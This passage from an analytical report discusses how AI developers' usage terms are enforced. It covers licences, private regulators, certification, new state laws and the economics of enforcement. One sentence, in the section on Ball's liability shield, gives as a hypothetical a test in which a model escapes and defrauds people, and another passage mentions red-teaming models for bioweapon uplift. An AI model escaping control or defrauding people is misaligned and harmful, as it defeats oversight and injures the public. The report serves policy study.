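| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Weak, because A had permission to use the service | None, because B never used the developer's computers |
| Trespass to chattels | Weak, unless A damaged the servers | None, because B never used the servers |
| Closing the account | Available at once | None, because B has no account |

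### Which terms developers will enforce first

Henderson and Lemley predict that market incentives will probably lead developers to enforce their anti-competitive terms long before the terms that protect the public. A rival model trained on a developer's outputs can take its customers, while a fake image of a stranger may not harm the developer unless the press or a regulator notices.

If the prediction is right, developers will most want to enforce the terms that are least likely to hold up in court. They may still be able to enforce them without a judge, by closing accounts or making threats. Henderson and Lemley report that AI companies have threatened researchers who published results the companies disliked, claiming that the researchers had broken the terms of service by distilling the companies' models.

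There is still little evidence for the prediction. xAI's suit against Terry Harwood is one counterexample, because it enforces a rule that protects the public. Henderson and Lemley give reasons to expect few lawsuits of either kind. A developer that sues over distillation may look hypocritical, because it trained its own models on other people's work, and it may provoke a ruling that strengthens preemption. The prediction is therefore easier to test on account closures and threats than on lawsuits, but developers publish little about closures or threats.

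### What a statute could do that a licence cannot

A statute binds people whether or not they have agreed to it. A law against making sexual images of people without their consent could apply to a developer's customer, to someone who downloaded a re-uploaded model and to a company that runs a "nudify" website, without anyone needing to trace a chain of licences. Henderson and Lemley note that many uses that developers prohibit, including child sexual abuse material and defamation, are already illegal in many places. They want legislatures or courts to ban the others that cause serious harm, or to let victims sue over them.

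A legislature can also distinguish harmful uses from those that merely hurt a developer's business, while terms of use often penalise both alike. Henderson and Lemley favour a law that would punish the person who makes the fake image and leave B free to train a competing model. They consider bans on competition legally doubtful and also bad policy, partly because such bans could help concentrate power in a few AI companies.

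They also think that relying on doubtful terms does harm, and they cite California's AI Transparency Act as an example of how policymakers may believe they have dealt with a risk when they have not. Careful researchers may also obey terms that people with bad intentions ignore. The terms for Meta's Llama 3.2 model, for instance, forbid users to get around its safety measures and make no exception for good-faith research, which often involves doing that.

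### Terms that protect developers from their own users

A law that lets injured people sue is useful only if they can get to court, and developers' terms can prevent this. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) examines terms collected in early 2025 from 86 generative AI tools. Research assistants coded each set of terms by hand, and at least two people reviewed each set. The sample combined the most visited AI websites with a law firm's list of products that interested its clients. It left out several products for large businesses, which often negotiate private contracts.

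| Term | Tools with the term (of 86) |
|---|---|
| Excludes or limits warranties | 84 |
| Requires users to cover the provider's losses from certain claims | 75 |
| Attempts to rule out negligence claims | 73 |
| Requires or provides for arbitration instead of court | 47 |
| Bars users from joining a class action | 44 |

Almost all the terms also let the provider change them without users' consent. Many limit what a user who wins a claim can recover, in some cases to $100, $50 or nothing. Only two providers promised to cover users if an output infringed someone's copyright. Arbitration clauses and bans on class actions were somewhat less common than in other online contracts, and many of the arbitration clauses let users take small claims to court.

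Courts enforce many of these terms more readily than Henderson and Lemley expect them to enforce use restrictions. A developer may therefore be unable to enforce a safety rule against a user in court but still able to stop that user from suing it. These terms bind only users, so a person who never used the tool but appears in a fake image made with it has not waived any rights, just as B in the earlier example made no promise.

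Newman and Sawicki recommend that legislatures void certain one-sided terms. They discuss a Senate bill that would let people sue over the misuse of their data and would void arbitration clauses and class-action bans in those cases. They want such laws to go further, because a limit on damages could still make a lawsuit pointless.

Newman and Sawicki also argue that voiding a term may not be enough, because people tend to obey terms that have no legal force. California has refused since 1872 to enforce clauses that stop employees from joining a competitor, but employers kept putting them in contracts and the clauses continued to influence workers. Newman and Sawicki therefore suggest penalties, such as a fine or a legal presumption of liability, for companies that keep using void terms, especially those that use several at once. Some states already fine employers for each worker given a void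 non-compete clause.

The same effect supports the argument that use restrictions can work without a lawsuit, but it also means that a void ban on competition could deter a lawful rival. A legislature that wanted to penalise void terms would have to choose carefully which ones to penalise. If it penalised every unenforceable term, developers might drop useful safety rules because they could not be sure the rules were valid. Newman and Sawicki avoid most of this problem by focusing on terms that take rights away from users.

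### Objections to relying on legislation

Hosted developers can close accounts without going to court, as Henderson and Lemley accept, and this is the main weakness in the case against private terms. The legal doubts about those terms therefore matter most for open-weight models and for outputs that have spread beyond the original user. Even if new statutes against misuse replaced private terms in court, hosted developers would keep most of their everyday discretion over accounts, so they could still overlook a harmful customer or shut out a competitor.

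Courts may also enforce some private terms. Henderson and Lemley say this is quite possible where the user accepted the terms directly, especially in regions that follow the *ProCD* decision. A specific rule that has little to do with copying, such as a ban on impersonating a real person, has the best chance, and the Reddit ruling makes enforcement somewhat more likely. They would welcome enforcement of some narrow rules against harmful uses, partly because private rules can cover speech that American governments may not ban. They would therefore keep some private terms but rely mainly on legislation, and they warn policymakers not to count on licences that no court has tested.

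Legislation can also go too far. Henderson and Lemley oppose proposals to restrict or ban open-source models. They also argue that a blanket private ban on using AI for medical diagnosis could harm the public if it became widespread. A statute with the same ban would be worse in one respect, because a doctor who disliked one developer's rule could switch to another developer but could not opt out of the law. They answer that legislation at least goes through a political process with public oversight, whereas a company writes its terms alone. This is a good reason to prefer legislatures as rule-makers, but it does not guarantee better rules.

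A statute also needs someone to enforce it. If a user made illegal images on a hosted service and showed them to no one, prosecutors and victims would still depend on the developer to notice and report them.

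## The case for repairing and supervising private enforcement

Developers and legislators both rely on each developer to notice misuse on its own service. Supporters of the third position accept this and try to change how developers act on what they know. Some would make licences clearer and add tools to track whether users obey them. Others would place each developer under a private regulator that answers to the government. A smaller repair would limit whom developers may punish, for example by protecting good-faith safety researchers from bans and lawsuits.

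### How responsible AI licences spread

Contractor and colleagues first circulated their proposal for responsible AI licences in 2020, two years before they published it. At that time, developers who worried about misuse had few ways to share their work. OpenAI, for example, at first released only a small version of its language model GPT-2 and offered the next model, GPT-3, only through its own servers. A licence seemed less drastic, but the proposal left enforcement to the owner of the intellectual property, who had to find breaches and be ready to take them to court or arbitration.

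Thousands of developers adopted behavioural-use licences. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, counted about 40,000 projects with such licences by the end of 2023, nearly all of them on Hugging Face. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) followed up with *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, which covered 1.7 million models on the site. Almost 650,000 of those models had a licence of any kind.

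| Date | Models with a responsible AI licence | Share of all licensed models |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 209 | 1% |
| January 2023 | 4,035 | 10% |
| January 2024 | 41,700 | 24% |
| 2025 | roughly 79,000 | 12% |

The table suggests that the number of restricted models kept growing while their share fell by about half, though the last count is an estimate from the published percentage and the two studies may have sorted licences differently. Ordinary open-source licences, which allow any use, covered 61.5% of licensed models in 2025.

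Adoption is also weak evidence of what developers want to enforce. Image generators were the most common type of model under these licences in the 2024 study, largely because of Stable Diffusion. People who adapt Stable Diffusion generally have to pass on its restrictions, so many of the 41,700 may carry a licence that their developers would not have chosen.

### Standard clauses

For the 2024 study, McDuff and colleagues also interviewed four developers who had released well-known projects under responsible AI licences. One said that licensing was "not our expertise" and would have taken resources the team did not have. Another had avoided modifying an existing licence because people would struggle to tell the versions apart. The researchers then compared 77 clauses from seven licences and found that the clauses covered only 22 kinds of restriction. They recommended a shared library of clauses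 for developers to choose from, with room for special rules in fields such as medicine.

With standard wording, a company lawyer who has read one licence will understand the next, and a court ruling on one clause would help people predict how courts will treat the same clause in thousands of other licences. Standard wording could also reduce one source of inconsistency, since two developers who mean to forbid the same thing would use the same words, though they could still enforce those words differently.

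The researchers built a website to test demand. A visitor chooses a research-only, proprietary or open licence and says whether it covers a model, source code or an application. The site then adds ten mandatory clauses, including bans on weapons and on altering a person's appearance without consent, and offers 15 optional ones. Between March 2024 and May 2025 visitors generated 308 licences, not counting obvious tests. About half the users customised the clauses. The most popular optional clause, a ban on intentionally deceiving others, appeared in a quarter of the licences.

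This shows some interest, given that the researchers hardly advertised the site, but 308 is tiny next to the hundreds of thousands of licensed models on Hugging Face. Some large developers have also moved away from restrictions. The Chinese company DeepSeek restricted the use of its V3 model but released R1 under the open-source MIT licence. The developers of Stable Diffusion switched to an open-source licence and later back. McDuff and colleagues think such changes reflect uncertainty about clauses that no court has tested.

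### Why finding a breach does not lead anyone to act

McDuff and colleagues conclude that tools for tracking whether users obey a licence are "severely lacking". Software companies already scan code to find out whether it contains someone else's licensed program. A similar scan might show that a company runs a particular model, but not that it uses the model to harass people. The researchers suggest several additions:

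- fingerprints, which are hidden patterns that identify a copy of a model
- watermarks, which are hidden signals in a model's output
- public forums where people can report violations

Suppose these tools work, and a watermark shows that a fake nude image came from a particular open-weight model. The model's developer still has to find out who made the image, show that this person accepted the licence, and pay for a lawsuit that, if Henderson and Lemley are right, it could well lose. The developer can give up at any point without breaking a promise to anyone. A university team that released a model for free may have no legal budget at all. The person in the image has the strongest reason to sue but usually cannot enforce the licence.

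Better detection mainly helps developers who already want to enforce their rules, but it could also help others indirectly. Prosecutors could use a watermark as evidence, and journalists could use a public list of complaints to see which breaches a developer had ignored. This would make neglect more embarrassing, though only for developers who care about their reputation.

A licence could also name someone other than the owner to enforce it. Contractor and colleagues mention that an owner's "designee" may bring a case, so a group of developers could in principle fund a shared body to pursue breaches of their standard clauses. Open-source programmers have agreed on principles for when to sue, but following them is voluntary. A developer could likewise decide not to appoint anyone.

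### Private regulators that developers must hire

A more ambitious repair takes some of the decision away from the developer. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) revise a plan they first released in 2019. Gillian Hadfield studies law and economics, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would have to buy oversight under the plan.

They start from two problems. Governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI and keep them up to date. AI companies have the skill, but when they write the rules they also decide questions of value, such as how much risk the public should bear, without answering to voters. The plan divides the work between them:

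1. The government sets an outcome. This can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle.
2. Private organisations develop ways to achieve the outcome and apply for a licence to regulate. The government tests whether their methods work.
3. Each developer must hire one of the licensed regulators, but can choose which one and can switch.
4. The regulator sets requirements for its clients, checks that they comply and can fine them.
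5. The government audits the regulators and can suspend, restrict or revoke their licences.

The regulators are supposed to compete on price and efficiency, not by offering weaker protection, since each must achieve the outcome the government sets to keep its licence.

Hadfield and Clark's main example is the risk that someone uses an advanced model to make a biological weapon. Under their proposal, the government would announce a date by which developers must hire a licensed company to attack their models to find weaknesses (red teaming). A public expert group would license only companies whose tests justify "high confidence" that a model does not help such an attacker. The group would decide what counts as high confidence and could raise the standard as attacks improved.

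A government could apply the same method to use restrictions, for example by limiting how often an image generator produces sexual images of real people without their consent. A licensed regulator would then sample requests on the developer's servers, test the filters and check what happened to the accounts of users who broke the rule. A developer that spared its best customers would have to explain why to an outsider with access to its records. These checks would address inconsistent and neglected enforcement more directly than a better licence could. They would do much less for open-weight models, and Hadfield and Clark accept that governments will struggle to control bad actors who have a model's weights.

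### Certification in exchange for legal protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) borrows the idea of competing private regulators but makes it voluntary. Ball was a fellow at Fathom, a policy organisation that sponsored a similar bill in California.

Under Ball's plan, a government commission licenses private bodies that write safety and security standards. A developer can ask one of these bodies to certify it, and the body audits the developer every year. In return, the developer gets a safe harbour, which protects it from tort claims (civil claims for harm, such as negligence claims) over other people's misuse of its model. The protection does not apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

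Ball thinks tort law is a poor way to govern the development of advanced AI. Judges and juries with no special knowledge would set the first safety standards, in whatever order cases arrived. Claimants would tend to sue the richest company involved, even if another company was more to blame. Ball also compares AI to the telephone network. Someone who loses money to a telephone fraudster cannot sue the phone company, because so many people use the network for so many purposes that no company could answer for all of them.

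| | Hadfield and Clark | Ball |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | The government sets the outcome, and private regulators decide how to achieve it | Private bodies write the standards, and a government commission checks that they are competent and independent |
| Who may withdraw approval | The government may revoke a regulator's licence | A private body may end a developer's protection; the government may revoke the body's licence, which ends protection for all its clients |
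| What happens to a developer that stays out | It breaks the law | It keeps operating but can be sued as before |
| What a victim of misuse can still claim | Whatever existing law allows, because the plan does not rely on a liability shield | Claims against the user, claims under statutes such as consumer protection law, and tort claims against a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent |

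The class action over Grok's alleged lack of safeguards shows how the last row could apply. If xAI had held a certificate under Ball's plan, ordinary carelessness would not have been enough for a tort claim over images that users made. The plaintiffs would have had to prove more serious misconduct or rely on a statute.

### Whether regulators would go easy on their clients

In both plans, the developer chooses and pays its regulator, so a regulator that finds too many problems may lose the client to a more lenient competitor. In The Dispatch's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, the policy researcher Anton Leicht compares the arrangement to credit rating agencies, which gave good ratings to very risky loans before the 2008 financial crisis. Investigators identified the failures only after the damage was done.

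Hadfield and Clark draw a different lesson from the rating agencies' failure. They note that the law had deliberately shielded the agencies from liability for their mistakes, and that no government body formally supervised them. They see a similar problem in the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, before which inspectors had repeatedly warned that the US aviation regulator's oversight was inadequate. They think private regulators can work if the government supervises them. They argue that this is easier than supervising the developers, since there might be five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. Regulators would also have a reason to expose rivals who cheat.

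This is a reasonable answer where the government can measure the outcome itself. Officials could test an image generator with a few thousand requests and compare the results with the regulator's report. The answer is weaker for rare disasters. A lenient regulator and a strict one would both report zero biological attacks until the first one happened, so the expert group would have to judge the quality of their methods. That takes technical skill, and the government's shortage of it is a main reason for the plan. The methods are also immature. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still very hard to build tests of AI systems that reliably measure what they are meant to.

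Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that competition among regulators is hard to sustain if only two or three companies build a particular kind of AI, because a regulator with two clients depends heavily on keeping both. Hadfield and Clark suggest limits on market share and rules that make switching easier, but easier switching also helps a developer leave a strict regulator. The plan then depends even more on the government's willingness to revoke licences, and they say it cannot make up for a lack of political will.

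Ball relies on a collective penalty to discourage companies from choosing private bodies with a reputation for leniency. Suppose companies A and B both choose the most lenient body, and B's poorly supervised model causes a major harm. The government can revoke the body's licence, and A then loses its protection from lawsuits along with B. Ball admits that this is a "blunt instrument". A government might also hesitate to use it if one body certified most of the industry, because revoking that body's licence would expose many careful companies to lawsuits at once. Ball does not say whether the people harmed by B's model would regain their right to sue.

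### Whether the shield costs victims more than it gains them

Ball's plan also gives up part of an old safeguard, the possibility of a lawsuit, in exchange for a new one. That possibility is a public backstop that works even if every regulator fails to act. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

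Leicht adds that the shield is attractive only while developers fear lawsuits. If lawmakers made liability law fairer to careful developers, fewer developers would seek certification, so supporters of the plan would have a reason to leave the law unpredictable. Governments might also let their own expertise decline if private bodies did most of the work. Leicht thinks only the state, not private bodies, can step in to stop a dangerous release, and would accept private governance only if governments built up their own capacity at the same time.

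Ball responds to the worry about victims by arguing that tort law already serves them badly. Only about half of the money awarded reaches them, with the rest going mostly to lawyers and administration, while a federal programme for people injured by vaccines delivers an estimated 85%. Ball adds that the shield leaves many claims intact, including those over harm from a developer's own use of its model, such as a test in which the model escapes and defrauds people.

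The comparison with vaccines supports Ball's plan less than it seems to because the plan, unlike the vaccine program, has no compensation fund. A victim who cannot sue the developer may only have a claim against a user who is anonymous or has no money. The telephone comparison is weakest for hosted models. Phone companies do not normally listen to calls, while the case for leaving enforcement to developers rests on their ability to read and refuse requests. It is hard to argue both that developers are best placed to stop misuse and that they should rarely be liable for carelessly allowing it.

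Ball offers two softer versions. The first would limit the shield to smaller incidents, such as those with less than $500 million in property damage. This would preserve lawsuits over catastrophes, but developers would always be shielded from claims by people depicted in fake nude images. The second would replace the shield with a rebuttable presumption, under which a court assumes that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the victim proves otherwise. Ball expects that some developers would then decline to join. A voluntary plan always faces this trade-off, because developers gain less from certification when victims keep more rights. Hadfield and Clark avoid it by making oversight compulsory, but their plan needs a legislature willing to compel the industry.

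### What governments have enacted

No American state appears to have enacted either plan in full by December 2026, though several have enacted parts. California came closest to adopting Ball's plan. The first version of its bill SB 813 offered "civil immunity" for harms from certified AI, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). By May 2025 legislators had weakened this to a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The bill stalled that year, and Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman told Axios in *Bill spotlight* (2025) that a new version would change the type of legal protection.

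The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 contains no legal shield. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. The agency must also write procedures for suspending organisations that have conflicts of interest or fail to follow proper standards. Developers don't have to hire these organisations, but those that do may pay market rates, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

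California therefore kept the voluntary part of Ball's plan and dropped the reward for joining. Developers may still want an audit to reassure customers or to show a court that they were careful. Newsom signed an order on 18 September to speed up the law's implementation, according to Fathom (2026). It is too early to know how many developers will take part.

A law signed on 6 July 2026 makes Illinois the first state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement follows in a second stage (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law. This is a narrower job than the one Hadfield and Clark have in mind for private regulators, who would also set requirements and collect fines.

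Other governments are at an earlier stage. Virginia ordered a study of independent verification in April 2026 (Fathom, 2026), and Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot programme, according to another Fathom statement. In July, members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on outside verification that Fathom (2026) called the most complete federal framework so far.

The new state laws also deal mainly with the risks of AI systems and developers' own compliance. California's law defines an audit as a check on the internal controls that a developer needs in order to comply with state law. If no state law requires a developer to enforce its acceptable use policy evenly, an auditor could approve its controls without asking why it banned one user and spared another.

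## Why an enforcer's interest can differ from the public's

A developer that bans one customer and spares another for the same breach may be making a sound business decision. The three positions on enforcement have different expectations about how often such a decision also protects the public. People who would leave enforcement to developers expect it to do so fairly often. Henderson and Lemley expect developers to protect their own business first. Supporters of supervision want to change what a developer gains or loses by acting. Economists have studied the same conflict between private and public interests in lawsuits since the 1970s.

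### Two tests for enforcement

A private party enforces a rule when its own gain exceeds its own costs. Enforcement benefits the public when the harm it prevents exceeds everyone's costs, including the defendant's, plus the harm from mistakes, such as punishing someone who did nothing wrong.

*The Social Versus the Private Incentive to Bring Suit in a Costly Legal System* (Shavell, 1982) compares a plaintiff's incentive to sue with the value of lawsuits to society. People considering a lawsuit weigh the award they expect against their own legal bill. The value of lawsuits to society depends on how much they lead people to take more care, which may have little to do with the size of the award. A lawsuit can therefore be profitable for the plaintiff and wasteful for society, or the reverse.

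People deciding whether to sue tend to ignore the legal costs they impose on others, which can lead to too many lawsuits, and the benefit to others when a lawsuit deters harm, which can lead to too few. Shavell (1997), in *The Fundamental Divergence Between the Private and the Social Motive*, extended this argument to settlements and spending on trials.

### Three invented cases

The figures in these cases are imaginary, and the developer is assumed to know them in advance.

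| | Developer's gain | Developer's cost | Net result for developer | Harm prevented | Everyone's costs | Net result for public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suing an abusive user | $20,000 | $100,000 | −$80,000 | $500,000 | $200,000 | +$300,000 |
| Suing a rival | $5 million | $1 million | +$4 million | $200,000 | $3 million | −$2.8 million |
| Banning a small account | $50,000 | $1,240 | +$48,760 | $50,000 | $1,000 | +$49,000 |
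| Banning a large account | $50,000 | $2,001,000 | −$1,951,000 | $50,000 | $1,000 | +$49,000 |

In a hypothetical case, a user downloads an open-weight model and makes fake nude images with it. A lawsuit would prevent $500,000 of harm, partly by deterring other users, but most of that benefit would go to people who have never dealt with the developer. The developer would lose $80,000 by suing, so it neglects the case. If the model ran on the developer's own servers, closing the user's account might cost $1,000, and even a $20,000 gain to the developer would justify it. Neglect is therefore most likely where only a lawsuit can stop the user.

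In the case of strategic abuse, the developer uses a safety rule as grounds to sue a competitor. It gains $5 million, mostly from customers who leave the competitor. The competitor loses about as much, so the public does not gain that money. The lawsuit prevents only $200,000 of harm, while the legal costs and the loss of a useful product come to $3 million.

A developer can treat the two accounts inconsistently even if it cares about the harm exactly as much as the public does. Banning either account would prevent $50,000 of harm and save the developer the same amount, which it would otherwise expect to pay for that harm. But one customer pays $240 a year and the other pays $2 million, so the developer bans only the small customer. The lost revenue is not a cost to the public, because a banned customer can spend the money elsewhere. That assumes the customer can switch easily. If a ban interrupted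 a hospital's lawful work, for example, the harm to patients would be a real loss to the public and might justify a milder penalty.

Anthropic's estimate of its revenue from customers who broke its rules suggests that large sums can be at stake, but it does not show that the company spared any customer because of what they paid.

### Sole and open rights to enforce

A developer is usually the only party that can enforce its terms. At the other extreme, a government could pay a bounty to anyone who catches an offender. In 1974, the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler proposed a similar system, in which private firms would catch offenders and keep the fines. England had paid bounties for centuries, until the nineteenth century.

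Landes and Posner (1974) argued in *The Private Enforcement of Law* that letting private enforcers keep the fines would lead to too much enforcement. Catching offenders is expensive, so a government can save money by catching a few and fining them heavily. Suppose an offence does $1,000 of harm and one offender in ten is caught. A fine of $10,000 then makes offenders pay for the harm on average, and the government can keep its police force small. But a bounty hunter who keeps the fine has reason to spend up to $10,000 on catching the next offender, which uses up the money the high fine was meant to save. Several bounty hunters may also investigate the same case, although only the first to bring it gets paid.

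This result depends on how courts set the fine. If they cut it to $5,000 once enforcers caught two offenders in ten, offenders would still pay $1,000 on average, and bounty hunters as a group would collect no more than before. But courts would have to know how many offenders escape, and nobody knows that for misuse of AI. Landes and Posner also compare private enforcers with an ideal public agency, and accept that real agencies may do worse than the ideal.

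An enforcer with the sole right to enforce a rule pursues fewer offenders than competing bounty hunters would, because it knows that catching more will deter others and leave it fewer fines to collect. In Landes and Posner's model, it still enforces too much, because it keeps every fine. But a developer usually collects nothing when it stops a user from hurting a stranger, so it has little reason to act, and its sole right prevents anyone else from enforcing the rule instead.

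One advantage of a sole right is that its holder can overlook harmless breaches, as some developers may do with robotics and harm reduction. Police officers and building inspectors also ignore some violations, whereas bounty hunters would pursue every violation that was profitable. But Landes and Posner expect public agencies to use this freedom reasonably well partly because legislators review their budgets every year, and developers face no such review. Even public agencies sometimes abuse the freedom, and Landes and Posner mention tax officials who treated the governing party's opponents more harshly than its supporters.

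Landes and Posner doubt that bounty hunters would often frame innocent people, because a true accusation is usually cheaper to prove than a false one. But a developer can close an account without proving anything to a judge. If it wrongly bans the small customer, it loses $240 a year, even if the customer loses months of work.

The law often gives the right to sue to the victim instead. Landes and Posner argue that this works well for most accidents and broken contracts, because victims usually know who is responsible and have lost enough to make suing worthwhile. It works badly when a price-fixing scheme costs each of a million buyers a few dollars. A class action in effect hands all their claims to one lawyer, who may accept a settlement that pays a generous fee and gives the buyers very little. People shown in fake nude images may have lost enough to sue, but the user who made them is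 often anonymous or has no money.

Letting more than one party enforce could still help with the large account. Landes and Posner note that offenders have less reason to bribe an enforcer if other enforcers remain free to act. Like a bribe, a $2 million subscription gives the developer a reason to overlook violations, but it would protect the customer less if victims could also sue.

### Which remedy changes which number

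| Remedy | Number it changes | Abusive user | Rival | Large account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for inaction | Cost of doing nothing | Developer sues if it expects a fine above $80,000 | No help | Developer bans the account if it expects a fine above $1,951,000 |
| Loser pays the winner's legal costs | Cost of suing | Helps if the developer is almost certain to win | Little help | No effect, because nobody sues |
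| Larger awards to the developer | Gain from suing | Developer sues if the award exceeds $100,000 | Makes the problem worse | No effect |
| Damages for abusive lawsuits | Cost of suing | No effect | Developer holds back if it expects to pay more than $4 million | No effect |
| Right for victims to sue the user | Victim's gain and cost replace the developer's | Victim sues if the likely award exceeds the cost | No effect | Victim has no reason to care what the account pays |

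Fines for inaction must exceed these thresholds if regulators miss some failures. If a regulator discovers one failure in four, the fine must exceed $320,000 to make the developer sue the abusive user, and $7.8 million to make it act against the large account. A flat fine high enough to deter ordinary neglect could therefore leave the most lucrative customers protected, unless the legislature tied the fine to the revenue from the account.

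Fee-shifting, which makes the loser pay the winner's legal costs, is a limited remedy. Suppose the developer gets its $20,000 only if it wins, and the other $100,000 of costs in the case is the user's legal bill. The developer would pay $200,000 if it lost, so suing would be worthwhile only if its chance of winning were better than 91% and the user could pay. Fee-shifting may not stop the lawsuit against the rival either. If the lawsuit alone scares away the rival's customers, the developer could lose in court, pay the whole $3 million and still come out $2 million ahead. Landes and Posner point out that fee-shifting also does not deter an enforcer who expects to win because the conduct breaks the letter of a rule, even if the rule was never meant to forbid it.

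Larger awards to whoever sues can keep violations from being neglected, but they also attract people who sue mainly for the money, as some copyright and patent owners have done. Giving victims the right to sue avoids some of this problem, though many victims could not afford a case without help from a law firm or an advocacy group.

Making a developer pay damages to victims works like fining it for inaction. *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) studies a platform whose paying customers interact with other people. Some customers are harmful, and the platform can spend money to find and block them. If harmful customers can pay for all the damage they do, making them liable is enough to keep them away. If they can pay little or nothing and the platform is not liable, the platform lets them in and spends nothing on detection.

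Suppose a harmful customer with no savings pays the platform $10 per interaction and gets $12 of value from it. One interaction in ten causes $200 of harm, an average of $20 per interaction. Society loses $8 per interaction, but the platform gains $10. If the platform had to pay $180 for each injury, it would expect to pay $18 per interaction and lose $8, the same as society. If it had to pay the full $200, it would lose $10 and spend too much on finding such customers. This calculation counts the customer's own benefit as a benefit to society. Someone who gives that benefit no weight, for example when it comes from harassment, would set the liability higher.

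Hua and Spier also find reasons to raise liability in some situations. If screening sometimes blocks harmless customers, the platform loses their fees and has less reason to screen. If the platform can charge harmful customers more once it detects them, it has more reason to keep them. Opponents of platform liability worry that it would discourage innovation. In *Foundations For Platform Liability* (2025), Spier and Van Loo argue that this concern should affect how much platforms pay and whether they are liable only when at fault, but should not rule out liability.

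### What the calculations leave out

The invented cases leave out several reasons a developer might enforce a rule at a loss, including reputation. If news of an unpunished abuser would cost the developer $100,000 in business, suing that user would become worthwhile. But that loss would still be far smaller than the value of the $2 million account.

Hua and Spier's results suggest that reputation can replace liability for a shopping website if buyers understand the risks, bear all the harm themselves and can see how carefully the website screens sellers. The website's incentive to screen weakens if buyers cannot see the screening, and it disappears if they ignore the harm because it falls entirely on other people. Fake nude images fit the last case, because the harm falls on the person shown rather than the user who wants the image. Spier and Van Loo likewise argue that market incentives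 are not enough, in part because many harms reach people outside a platform's network.

Landes and Posner note that parties keep most contracts because each side wants the other's future business. A company that builds its products on a developer's model may follow the developer's rules for this reason alone, while someone who opens accounts under false names has little future business to lose. But a large customer can also threaten to leave, which may make the developer more lenient towards the customers that pay it most.

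Employees' values can also change a developer's decisions. Staff may insist on stopping abuse even when it costs the company money, and a developer that competes for skilled workers may listen to them. But staff may also push for strict treatment of lawful uses they dislike, which would benefit the public less.

Finally, a developer may fear regulation. If it thinks a scandal has a 10% chance of leading to a law costing it $1 million, preventing the scandal is worth another $100,000 to it, which would be enough to make it sue the abusive user. But the law would also apply to its competitors, and one developer's care cannot prevent a scandal at another, so each may leave the expense to the others.

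## How owners of copyrights and patents have used the choice to sue

An American copyright or patent owner can generally sue an infringer, offer a licence or ignore the infringement, and nobody can make the owner choose differently. Owners have had this choice for much longer than AI developers, so their record is a way to check the economists' predictions. It provides better evidence of abuse than of neglect, because courts keep files only on the lawsuits that owners bring.

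### Suing unnamed downloaders

A film company that wants to sue people for sharing its films online usually doesn't know their names at first. When they share a film through the file-sharing system BitTorrent, the company can see their IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. It sues the unknown users as "John Doe," asks the court to order their internet providers to identify the account holders, and then offers to settle.

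Sag (2015), in *Copyright Trolling, An Empirical Study*, examined copyright suits filed in federal courts since 2001. Settlements were usually between $2,000 and $4,000, less than the cost of even a basic defence. A defendant who refused to settle risked damages of up to $150,000 per film. Of the 3,817 copyright suits filed in 2013, 1,667 were against John Does, and 1,267 of those concerned pornography. Sag thinks seeking settlements works especially well in pornography cases because people will pay to avoid embarrassment, even if the accusation is false.

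Sag and Haskell (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts of Copyright Trolling*, updated the figures.

| Year | Suits against John Does | All other federal copyright suits | John Doe share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 77 | 1,906 | 4% |
| 2012 | 1,401 | 1,829 | 43% |
| 2014 | 2,204 | 2,068 | 52% |
| 2015 | 2,930 | 2,149 | 58% |
| 2016 | 1,362 | 2,319 | 37% |

Some of these suits named thousands of people. Sag and Haskell counted at least 170,000 IP addresses that owners had targeted since 2010. But few owners took part, and one pornography company, Malibu Media, filed 62% of the John Doe suits in 2015 and 2016.

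Sag defines trolling as suing mainly to make money from lawsuits, rather than to recover losses or deter infringement. The American recording industry targeted more than 35,000 people between 2003 and 2008, but Sag and Haskell do not call that trolling, because the industry wanted to push people back to buying music. This definition closely matches strategic abuse and is just as hard to apply, since a company can want both settlements and fewer infringers. Balganesh and Gelbach (2016), in a reply to Sag, note that such suits make economic sense only if someone combines the claims against many people. Combining claims doesn't by itself make the suits abusive, because class actions also combine claims too small to pursue separately.

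A stronger sign of abuse is that owners can profit from these suits even when the defendant did nothing wrong. An IP address identifies an internet account, which a whole household may share. Sag told the file-sharing news site TorrentFreak that a lawyer new to these cases needs 50 to 100 hours to work out how to respond (*Law Professor Shows How to Fight Copyright Trolls*, 2017). At an illustrative $300 an hour, that is at least $15,000, so an innocent person saves money by settling for $3,000. Sag and Haskell say owners target innocent and guilty people indiscriminately, but they wrote their article partly as a guide for defendants and do not measure how many defendants were innocent.

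Judges later made the business harder by stopping owners from suing hundreds or thousands of people at once and by ruling that an IP address alone was not enough evidence. Nearly all owners then gave up, according to TorrentFreak's *Lawsuits Continue to Put U.S. BitTorrent Pirates in a Financial Hurt Locker*. Sag had written in 2015 that such suits were viable only if an owner could sue many people together.

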